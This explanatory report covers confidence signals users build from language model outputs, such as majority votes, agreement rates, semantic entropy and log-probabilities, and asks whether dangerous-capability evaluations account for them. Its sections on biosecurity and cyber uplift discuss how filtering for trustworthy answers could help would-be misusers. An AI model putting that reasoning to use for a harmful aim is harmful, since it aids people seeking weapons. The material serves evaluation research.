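# Confidence signals that users build from AI outputs, and whether misuse evaluations account for them

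## Confidence signals and why they matter for misuse

Large language models usually answer questions in the same assured tone whether they are right or wrong, so users need another way to judge how far to trust a particular answer. They can ask the same question twenty times and see whether the answer changes, read the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or ask a different model. A user-built confidence signal is an estimate of an answer's reliability that the user computes from model outputs, rather than one the model states.

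Developers commonly use these signals to decide when a cheap model should pass a question to an expensive one or to a person. The signals matter for misuse because evaluators often describe how dangerous a model is by the share of questions it gets right. A user who can pick out the right answers gets more from the model than that share suggests. It is harder to say how much more, and whether the difference matters outside a question-and-answer test.

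### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random with those weights. That token joins the text and the computation starts again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. In the notation of *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the probability of drawing token i at temperature T is

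P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only two tokens are in play, "Canberra" with a logit of 2 and "Sydney" with a logit of 1. At temperature 1 the model writes "Canberra" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always takes the top-scoring token.

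The simplest reason a model gives different answers to the same question is that it samples each answer at random. Early tokens have a disproportionate effect because everything later depends on them. For example, once the model has written "Sydney", it goes on to write about Sydney.

Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions changes the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes that order. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on four small models and found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shift noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly move. Answers are therefore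 most likely to change on questions without a dominant answer. Users also can't always choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let them set it.

The way a question is presented can also change a model's answer, sometimes more often than chance does. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, tested a commercial model called JEV, which returns a probability for each multiple-choice option in one pass instead of writing text. They used WMDP, a public benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. On its 1,987 cybersecurity questions, four identical calls produced differing answers 9.2% of the time. When the researchers rotated the order of the answer options instead, the figure was 37.4%. Total accuracy varied by less than a point across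 the four orderings, so the score alone would not have revealed these changes.

### Where a confidence signal can come from

The obvious way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask how sure it is, but this stated confidence tends to be too high. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, attribute this to models learning to predict the next token from text that seldom contains admissions of ignorance. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, add that the reported scores cluster at the top of the scale. They gave trivia questions to a small model, Qwen3-8B, then asked it whether each answer was right and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. Any cut-off that accepted a useful share of the correct answers also accepted 24% of the incorrect ones.

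Users can get better confidence signals from indirect evidence. One such signal is the agreement rate, the share of repeated samples from one model that give the most common answer. A user who adopts that answer is taking a majority vote. Another is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token, which some providers return with the text. Agreement between different models is also informative to the extent that separately built systems make different mistakes.

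### Telling a good signal from a bad one

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gap is ten points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. JEV's ECE was 0.034 across all the benchmarks that Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares ran.

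A perfectly calibrated confidence signal can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its user can't tell from the signal which 30% of the answers are wrong. The user needs a signal that ranks right answers above wrong ones. For decades, statisticians have studied predictors that may decline to answer, an idea that *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) credits to a 1970 paper by Chow.

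Five invented answers illustrate the measures. The rows run from the highest signal to the lowest. For each row, the last two columns show what happens if the user accepts that answer and all those above it.

| Question | Model's answer | Signal | Right? | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Canada | Ottawa | 0.9 | yes | 20% | 100% |
| Capital of Kenya | Nairobi | 0.8 | yes | 40% | 100% |
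| Capital of Australia | Sydney | 0.7 | no | 60% | 67% |
| Capital of Mongolia | Ulaanbaatar | 0.6 | yes | 80% | 75% |
| Capital of Kazakhstan | Almaty | 0.3 | no | 100% | 60% |

Coverage is the share of questions on which the user accepts the model's answer. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on those accepted answers, and selective risk is the error rate on them. A user who accepts only answers with a signal of 0.8 or more gets 40% coverage and no errors. A user who accepts every answer gets the model's overall accuracy of 60%.

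AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher signal than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right answer ranks higher in all but one, where Ulaanbaatar ranks below Sydney, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random signal would score 0.5 on average. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher signals than right ones.

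Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Here it runs 0%, 0%, 33%, 25%, 40%. The dip at 80% coverage occurs because there are only five questions; with thousands, the curve of a decent signal climbs fairly steadily. This curve's average height is about 0.20. Even a perfect ranking would average 0.13, because accepting all five answers means accepting the two wrong ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore reports only the excess over the perfect ranking, which here is about 0.07.

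Someone filtering answers cares about one point on that curve, the share of answers they can keep at an error rate they accept. That share can vary greatly with the signal. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two signals for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With errors held to 10%, filtering by the average log-likelihood of the answer kept 0.9% of the questions, while filtering by the model's check of its own answer kept 46.3%. On a second benchmark, TruthfulQA, self-checking helped much less, and a different likelihood score did better.

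The reliability of a confidence cut-off also varies by subject. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares found that answers to which JEV gave a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong 3.9% of the time on WMDP's biology questions and 7.5% of the time on its cybersecurity questions. The error rate was 38.1% on a set of questions about the biology literature, though only 21 answers there met the cut-off. To learn what "0.9" means on an unfamiliar subject, a user needs a set of questions from that subject whose answers they already know, which is a bigger obstacle for an amateur than for an expert.

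### Three different accuracies

People confuse the accuracy of one answer with the accuracy after combining several answers and the accuracy on the answers a user chooses to trust. The JEV audit includes all three for the same questions. On WMDP's cybersecurity set, a single call was right about 63% of the time. Averaging the probabilities over four orderings of the options raised accuracy to 67.1%, and a majority vote over the same four calls raised it to 65.2%. Accuracy on the most confident 60% of single-call answers was 78.9%. On the biology questions, a single call scored 85.2%, averaging added half a percentage point (within the margin of error), and the most confident 60% of answers were 97.1% accurate.

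Combining changes some answers but keeps every question, whereas choosing drops questions without changing any answers, so it adds nothing to the model's knowledge. Choosing also discards correct answers. By subtraction, JEV was right on about 67% of the withheld biology questions and 40% of the withheld cybersecurity ones.

These results come from one unusual model answering multiple-choice questions, and they don't carry over directly to a chatbot writing paragraphs. They do show how much a model's overall accuracy can differ from the accuracy a selective user gets on the answers they keep. An evaluator who reported 85% for the biology questions would be correct about the model overall but would understate the selective user's accuracy by twelve points.

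### When one mistake ruins the result

For most purposes, the difference between 80% and 95% accuracy hardly matters. A student who gets four in five trivia questions right has done well. The difference matters when each step depends on the one before and a single error ruins the result, as in a long calculation or a program with no tests. If each of ten steps is right with probability 0.80, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.80¹⁰, or about 11%. At 0.95 per step, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which is more than five times as high.

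But a filter doesn't supply correct answers for the steps it rejects. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a signal accepts its answers to six steps out of ten, with 95% accuracy. The model's answers to the other four must then be right only 57.5% of the time, since the two groups average out at 80%. If the user relies on those answers anyway, the chance of getting all ten steps right is 0.95⁶ × 0.575⁴, or about 8%, and the filter has made no difference. If a textbook or a colleague supplies the missing four at 80% accuracy, the chance is 30%. It reaches 60% only if the other source is as accurate as the accepted answers. A user with no other source still benefits from knowing which answers to doubt, but has nothing better to replace them with.

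Treating the steps as independent is a simplification that usually underestimates the chance of success. If all ten steps rest on one underlying fact, they are either all right or all wrong, and the chance of getting them all right is close to 80% even with no filter.

Feedback affects this calculation more than anything else. If the user learns only that a ten-step chain has failed and starts again with fresh answers, they need about nine complete runs on average at 80% accuracy per step, and fewer than two at 95%. If they can spot each wrong step at once and redo it, the ten steps take 12.5 tries on average at 80% and 10.5 at 95%, so better answers save two tries. Both calculations assume that a second attempt can produce a different answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, retrying doesn't help, and the agreement rate will be misleadingly high.

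### Does knowing what to trust add to hazard?

A person attempting something harmful has limited time and materials, and failed attempts use up both and may attract attention. Knowing which AI answers to trust helps them fail less often. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, lists reliability, speed, scale and concealment among the things that make a capability significantly dangerous when AI improves them. A confidence signal makes the user's results more reliable without changing the model.

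In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals do, because a refusal is easy to recognise and a wrong answer leads people down dead ends. The novices in their study were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of those with model access tried to verify outputs, yet the answers they were completely confident in scored only about 45% on average. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise an incorrect response. A confidence signal that users build themselves could weaken this deterrent, because counting how often an answer recurs takes no knowledge of biology.

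The opposing view is that getting good instructions was never the main obstacle. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, agrees that non-experts can't judge AI guidance, but argues that even error-free instructions would leave them without laboratory skill or the ability to adapt a procedure to local conditions. Her main evidence is historical. A Soviet facility in Kazakhstan received extensive protocols and samples for a weapon designed elsewhere, but production still took five years and needed the original scientists on site. No confidence signal would have shortened that by much. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues partly fits her account, since 5.2% of novices with language models completed the core tasks, against 6.6% with the internet alone. But only nine of 153 people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a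 moderate effect, and it used models from mid-2025. Wrong text did hurt in one task, where participants with models requested materials sooner than the others but chose the right ones no more often.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't write down, may create a false sense of security. Anthropic's own position has moved in their direction. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the risk assessment for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known chemical or biological weapons.

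The disagreement is about where the bottleneck lies. According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, AI changes a great deal if the difficulty is finding information, and much less if it is carrying out physical procedures that depend on feel and practice. The bottleneck differs by field, and the value of a confidence signal also depends on how quickly and clearly users can check an answer. Cyber operations take place entirely on computers, so nearly all the work is text and code, but code can often be run and checked within seconds, so a confidence signal adds little. Laboratory feedback is slow and often ambiguous, so knowing the right answer in advance is more valuable, but skill and materials limit what anyone can do with it.

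## Majority votes over repeated samples

The agreement rate is the easiest confidence signal to build because it requires only a model's answers to the same question in several separate conversations. Researchers devised majority voting to make answers more accurate, and it was later used as a confidence signal. Its value as a signal depends mainly on whether the model's wrong answers differ from one another.

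### Counting the votes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the majority vote, which they called self-consistency, for models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models usually produced a single chain of reasoning by taking the top-scoring token at every step. The researchers instead sampled 40 chains at a temperature above zero and kept the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Their explanation was that several lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to reach the same answer as each other.

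If K samples give the answers a₁, a₂, … a_K, the majority vote is

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if the i-th answer is a and 0 otherwise, and argmax picks the answer with the highest count. The agreement rate is C = n/K, where n is the number of votes for â. If a user asks for the capital of Australia 20 times and gets Canberra 16 times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once, the vote is Canberra and the agreement rate is 0.8. Evaluators who report how often such a vote is right call the score consensus@k.

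The share of K samples that give a particular answer is only an estimate of p, the share that would give it if sampling continued indefinitely. The estimate's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/K). For p = 0.8, that is 18 percentage points with five samples, nine with 20 and six with 50. Even 20 identical answers are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that would answer differently up to 14% of the time.

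Small samples also tend to overstate how strongly a model prefers its most common answer. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one among five samples has an average share of 69%, and its share is at least 80% in three cases out of eight. A cut-off of 80% therefore accepts more guesses at five samples than at 50. Taking more samples corrects this by measuring the model's preference more precisely, but it adds no new evidence about whether the preferred answer is true.

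### When voting raises accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote over five independent samples is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

With 25 votes the figure is about 85%. If the model picks the right answer 40% of the time, the same arithmetic gives 32% with five votes and 15% with 25. Voting raises the chance of getting whichever answer the model already gives most often. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy would be 50% with or without voting, even though voting changes the chance of a correct answer on every question.

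When there are more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any other, even without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers vary. If seven wrong answers get 10% each, the right answer wins given enough samples. If a single wrong answer gets 40%, the right answer loses, and more samples make the loss more certain.

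The guide also says that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, with little to gain after about 40. That holds for questions where the right answer is already the most common one. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark with four options per question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on a few questions outweighed small losses on many. Llama's figures are weak evidence, since random guessing would score 25%.

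### Grouping answers by meaning

Votes are easy to count when the answers are letters or numbers. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same group if a language model judged that each implied the other, given the question. They compared each new answer with one member of each existing group and started a new group if none matched.

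From the groups they computed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings vary:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The original version calculates P(c) by adding up the probabilities of the sampled texts in that group. A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples instead, so it works on any chatbot. It performed about as well.

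The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when all mean the same thing, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all differ. Eight votes for Canberra and two for Sydney give 0.50, while eight for Canberra, one for Sydney and one for Melbourne give 0.64. The agreement rate is 0.8 in both cases, but the entropy also depends on how the minority splits.

With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 pairings of models and question sets. Entropy computed by counting every wording as a separate answer scored 0.69. P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct, scored 0.70. For longer texts such as biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split the text into individual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions.

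The grouping can go wrong. Asked for the year or date a British broadcaster launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Others have replaced entailment with simpler tests. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), which compares languages, turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. The choice of test may hardly matter for short answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found no significant difference when they matched the text directly.

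Even with better grouping, the method doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time. Farquhar and colleagues say this explicitly, and they designed the method to catch arbitrary errors, meaning wrong answers that change from one random draw to the next.

### When agreement says nothing

A model could give the right answer 80% of the time on half of a test's questions, and one particular wrong answer 80% of the time on the other half. With enough samples, the agreement rate would be about 0.8 on every question, and the majority vote would be right on half of them. The agreement rate would then predict whether the vote is right no better than a coin toss, with an AUROC of 0.5.

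Now suppose that on the second half the samples scatter evenly over five wrong answers instead. Agreement there drops to around 0.2 or 0.3, and a cut-off of 0.6 separates right from wrong almost perfectly. The vote is still right on half the questions, but agreement has gone from a useless signal to an excellent one only because the pattern of mistakes has changed.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same mistake. They counted a model's wrong top-scoring answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples drawn at temperature 0.5 meant the same thing as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, checking for agreement will catch a shrinking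 share of the remaining errors.

For one Llama model on school science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers varied across samples and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The second figure is low almost by definition, since the researchers picked those errors because the samples agreed. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives a similar example in which five samples share one wrong meaning, so their entropy is zero, as low as for a well-known fact. The number of such errors also depends on the temperature. *HACK* (2025) found more low-entropy wrong answers at temperature 0.5 than at 1, so Tan and colleagues would probably have found fewer at a higher temperature. A user who lowers the temperature to get better answers also weakens the signal.

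### An audit of GPT-4.1

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) reports how well the agreement rate predicts correctness on hard questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each compared either two of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models (nano, mini and the full model) or two ways of prompting mini. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

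Ding measured the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was right. It was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, and ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Given the accuracies involved, and ignoring ties, those two values correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.62, which is a poor signal, and 0.87, which is a good one. Agreement was a better signal on AIME than on GPQA every time.

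The correlation was lowest for the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA. The agreement rate was at least 0.8 on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40–56%). The error rate on all GPQA questions was 52%, so a user who discarded the low-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate by four percentage points. The same cut-off worked much better for GPT-4.1-mini with a step-by-step reasoning prompt, keeping 59% of the questions and lowering the error rate from 42% to 28%. In a smaller check on three Claude models, the largest again had the highest agreement but not the highest accuracy.

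On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who tried them, whatever wording they used, so chance in sampling doesn't explain these mistakes. A few of those questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the model look worse than it is.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding asked 48 GPQA questions in the original order and in two random orders, with 50 samples each time. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for the full model, though the margins of error overlap. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the full model. Both models picked option D about 15% of the time regardless of its content. Reordering the options between samples helps users avoid mistaking a model's preference for a letter for confidence in the answer.

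The audit has clear limits. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and isn't a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with the version fixed, and the full model again had higher agreement than mini at the same accuracy.

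### Stronger models and harmful mistakes

Newer models make fewer errors, but many of their remaining errors are consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of finance questions. They mostly varied the questions rather than repeating them unchanged, for example by paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text. They then scored the consistency of the answers to the original and three variants from 0 to 1. Of the wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases every variant produced the same wrong answer. A stricter cut-off would have removed few of these, since most had perfect or near-perfect scores.

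The same data look better from the user's side, because dropping answers below the cut-off lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A third of the dropped answers were wrong, and they contained 40% of the errors despite making up only 10% of all answers. The table shows these results alongside those for GPQA, with a cut-off of 0.75 for Bahuguna's models and 0.8 for the others.

| Source | Model and questions | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
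|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahuguna | Llama-3-8B, GPQA | 31% | 18% | 29% |
| Bahuguna | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 37% | 30% | 53% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1, GPQA | 48% | 77% | 52% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, GPQA | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 91% | 90% | 94% |

The gain from filtering ranges from slightly negative to 16 points, and accuracy alone doesn't predict it. Llama's most consistent answers were no better than its least consistent ones, while Qwen was only six points more accurate than Llama but gained the most of any model in the table. The gain has to be measured separately for each subject, as does the meaning of a cut-off.

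Results conflict on whether multiple-choice tests understate the signal. They may do so because four options force wrong answers to coincide, while open questions let them vary. Ding's results fit this explanation, but the finance results don't. On the finance set that required free-form calculation, 83% of the errors were consistent, compared with 48% to 60% on the multiple-choice sets.

Averages also treat all mistakes as equally bad. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could seriously harm a patient. They measured confidence by how consistent the answers were over repeated samples, with 100 meaning that every sample was the same. When the models had no reference material, confidence averaged 94.9 for right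 answers and 87.8 for harmful wrong ones. Because most answers are near the top of the scale, a gap this small could still allow a useful ranking, but it leaves little room for a simple cut-off.

They then took majority votes from eight of the models, usually over 20 samples. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, and harmful errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1% of answers. Harmful errors with a confidence of at least 80 made up 6.9% of answers, so a user who trusted every answer with that much confidence would have accepted about three-quarters of the harmful errors.

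### Reasoning models

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one usually says little about reasoning, because the two also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, got around this with two Qwen3 models, of eight billion and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. The parameters are the same either way. Althoubi drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

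Collision = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. Six wrong samples that split four to two have a collision rate of (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. If all six were different, it would be zero.

Reasoning raised the collision rate in all ten comparisons, typically by 0.13. The reasoning version gets more questions right, so the two versions make their mistakes on different questions, but the effect remained when Althoubi looked only at questions that both often got wrong. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it.

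That makes agreement less informative about any given mistake, but there are also fewer mistakes. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were correct on 37% of questions without reasoning and on 14% with reasoning. The AUROC of the agreement rate fell only a little with reasoning, from about 0.95 to 0.93 on the 500 mathematics problems and from about 0.88 to 0.82 on the other four benchmarks.

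Agreement is therefore a much better signal here than it was for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. Part of the difference is guessing. On a multiple-choice test, some right answers are lucky guesses, and no signal computed from the model's output can tell them from unlucky ones. Althoubi derives the highest AUROC that this allows. With four options, a model with accuracy a knows the answer on a fraction k = (a − 0.25)/0.75 of the questions, assuming it guesses evenly on the rest. Right answers that it knows can rank above every wrong one, while lucky guesses rank above a wrong one half the time, so

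Highest AUROC = k/a + ½(1 − k/a)

Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA, which puts the AUROC ceiling at 0.735, and its agreement rate reached 0.605. The same formula gives a ceiling of 0.82 for GPT-4.1, which scored 48%. GPT-4.1's estimated AUROC of 0.62 is far below that, so guessing explains only part of the weakness, and the rest must come from repeated mistakes.

Zollo and colleagues found that the agreement rate performed similarly in nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC averaged 0.84 across 36 pairings of a model with a mathematics or question-answering task, with 100 samples per question. All the models in these two studies are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The models in the finance study are closer to the leading ones, but none of the three studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

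### Agreement compared with other signals

Agreement between samples clearly outperformed the alternatives in Zollo and colleagues' tests. Token probabilities averaged over the response had an AUROC of 0.66, and the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64. Agreement was also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.09, compared with 0.20 and 0.27 for the alternatives. But it used 100 samples, while token probabilities need only one response and stated confidence needs two.

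Ding's comparison is less clear-cut. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1-mini, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence averaged over ten ratings, and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. Stated confidence had the best risk-coverage curve, but only on the 39 questions for which the model gave a usable rating. On AIME, the model gave usable ratings for only three of 50 questions, which made stated confidence nearly useless there.

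The advantage of majority votes over stated confidence may shrink as models improve. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.20 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are based on different questions than Zollo and colleagues used, and they don't measure ranking. Still, users who ask a current frontier model how sure it is may get a better-calibrated estimate than users of small models do.

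Users can also combine a model's stated confidence with its agreement rate. Wang and Stengel-Eskin note that a model will often endorse several incompatible answers. If it states 90% confidence that Canberra is Australia's capital and, in a separate conversation, 90% confidence that Sydney is, neither figure means much. They ask the model about its main answer and several rivals separately, then divide its confidence in the main answer by the total, which gives 50% in this example. They then average the result with the agreement rate. With ten calls to the model, this was better calibrated than the agreement rate alone with 100 calls.

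Combining signals does less to improve the vote itself. In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by its length-adjusted probability and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote, because the model gave all its chains similar probabilities. Althoubi tested seven confidence-weighted methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time. A score that merged six signals ranked answers no better than agreement alone on benchmarks other than the one used to fit it.

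### Getting by with fewer samples

A user can stop sampling early. Once an answer has 26 votes out of a planned 50, the remaining samples can't change the result. Looser rules stop sampling as soon as the answers show a consensus. Ding replayed the stored samples under a stopping rule of this kind. It needed 19.8 samples on average instead of 50 and produced the same error rate, 60.3%. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, it used 82% fewer samples.

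Bahuguna tried a version that draws eight samples, accepts the most common answer if at least 75% of them agree on it, and otherwise continues to 64. With Qwen, it used 40 samples on average and scored 36.8%, against 36.9% for the full vote. Stopping early makes the vote cost less but doesn't make its answers more reliable.

Zollo and colleagues further reduced the number of responses needed to one per question, after a preparation step. This step requires a collection of questions from the relevant field but no answer key. For each question, the user draws two responses, records the token probability of the first, and checks whether the two give the same answer. One comparison provides almost no information about a single question, but averaging many comparisons gives a useful estimate. If 700 out of 1,000 responses with a token probability near 0.9 match their second response, then a response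 with that probability has, on average, a 70% chance of its answer being repeated. The method fits a curve to these results that never falls as the token probability rises, and uses it to estimate the agreement rate for any later response from its token probability.

This lowered the calibration error of token probabilities from 0.20 to 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 for 100 samples per question. It didn't improve the ranking, since the curve mostly preserves the order of the answers. To improve the ranking, the researchers trained a small predictor on the model's internal state, using five responses per training question, which raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.71. A variant that used only the text of the prompt and response, converted into numbers by an outside model, did about as well, so the approach also works on models that users can reach only through an API. Drawing 100 samples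 still ranked answers far better, with an AUROC of 0.84.

The method appeals to amateurs because preparing the signal takes no knowledge of the subject. But it calibrates confidence to how often the sampled answers agree, not how often they are correct. GPT-4.1's average agreement rate on GPQA was 89% and its accuracy was 48%, so a perfectly fitted version of the method would report an average confidence of roughly 80% or more in answers that are wrong about half the time. Users could detect this gap only by testing the method on questions with known answers.

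## What token probabilities reveal

A model computes a probability for every token it generates, so a user who can see these probabilities gets a confidence signal from a single response, without the many responses a majority vote requires. But token probabilities measure how predictable a text is to the model, not how likely the text is to be true. The two can be close when a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, but they diverge when it reasons at length first.

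### From scores to log-probabilities

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. At temperature 1, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a model is asked "Which city is the capital of Australia?" with the options (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth. It computes a logit of 3 for B, 2 for A, and 0 for both C and D, and all other tokens are negligible. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 1 and 1, which add up to 29.5, so the probabilities are 68% for B, 25% for A and 3.4% each for C and D. Adding 10 to all four logits would not change these probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

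APIs that return token probabilities usually give them as log-probabilities. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative, so values nearer zero mean higher confidence. A log-probability of -0.105 means about 90%, -0.69 means 50% and -2.3 means 10%. Raising e to the power of the log-probability converts it back to a probability. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of thousands of such numbers becomes too small for a computer to store. Adding their logarithms instead avoids this problem.

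*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for developers who use Google's models, describes Gemini labelling an example comment that is lukewarm about a restaurant. The label "Neutral" has a log-probability of -0.0214 (a probability of 97.9%), and "Positive" has -4.8219 (0.8%). Dong suggests accepting a label only when its probability is above a cut-off such as 90%, or passing the comment to a person when the top two labels have similar probabilities.

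### Five signals from one question

The table computes five common signals for the Canberra question. The inputs to the last two are also invented.

| Signal | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 20.1 / 29.5 | 0.68 |
| Margin over the runner-up | 0.68 − 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Entropy over the options | −(0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 2 × 0.034 ln 0.034) | 0.84 |
| Length-normalised probability of "It is Canberra" | (0.40 × 0.95 × 0.68)^(1/3) | 0.64 |
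| P(True) for "Canberra" | 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) | 0.90 |

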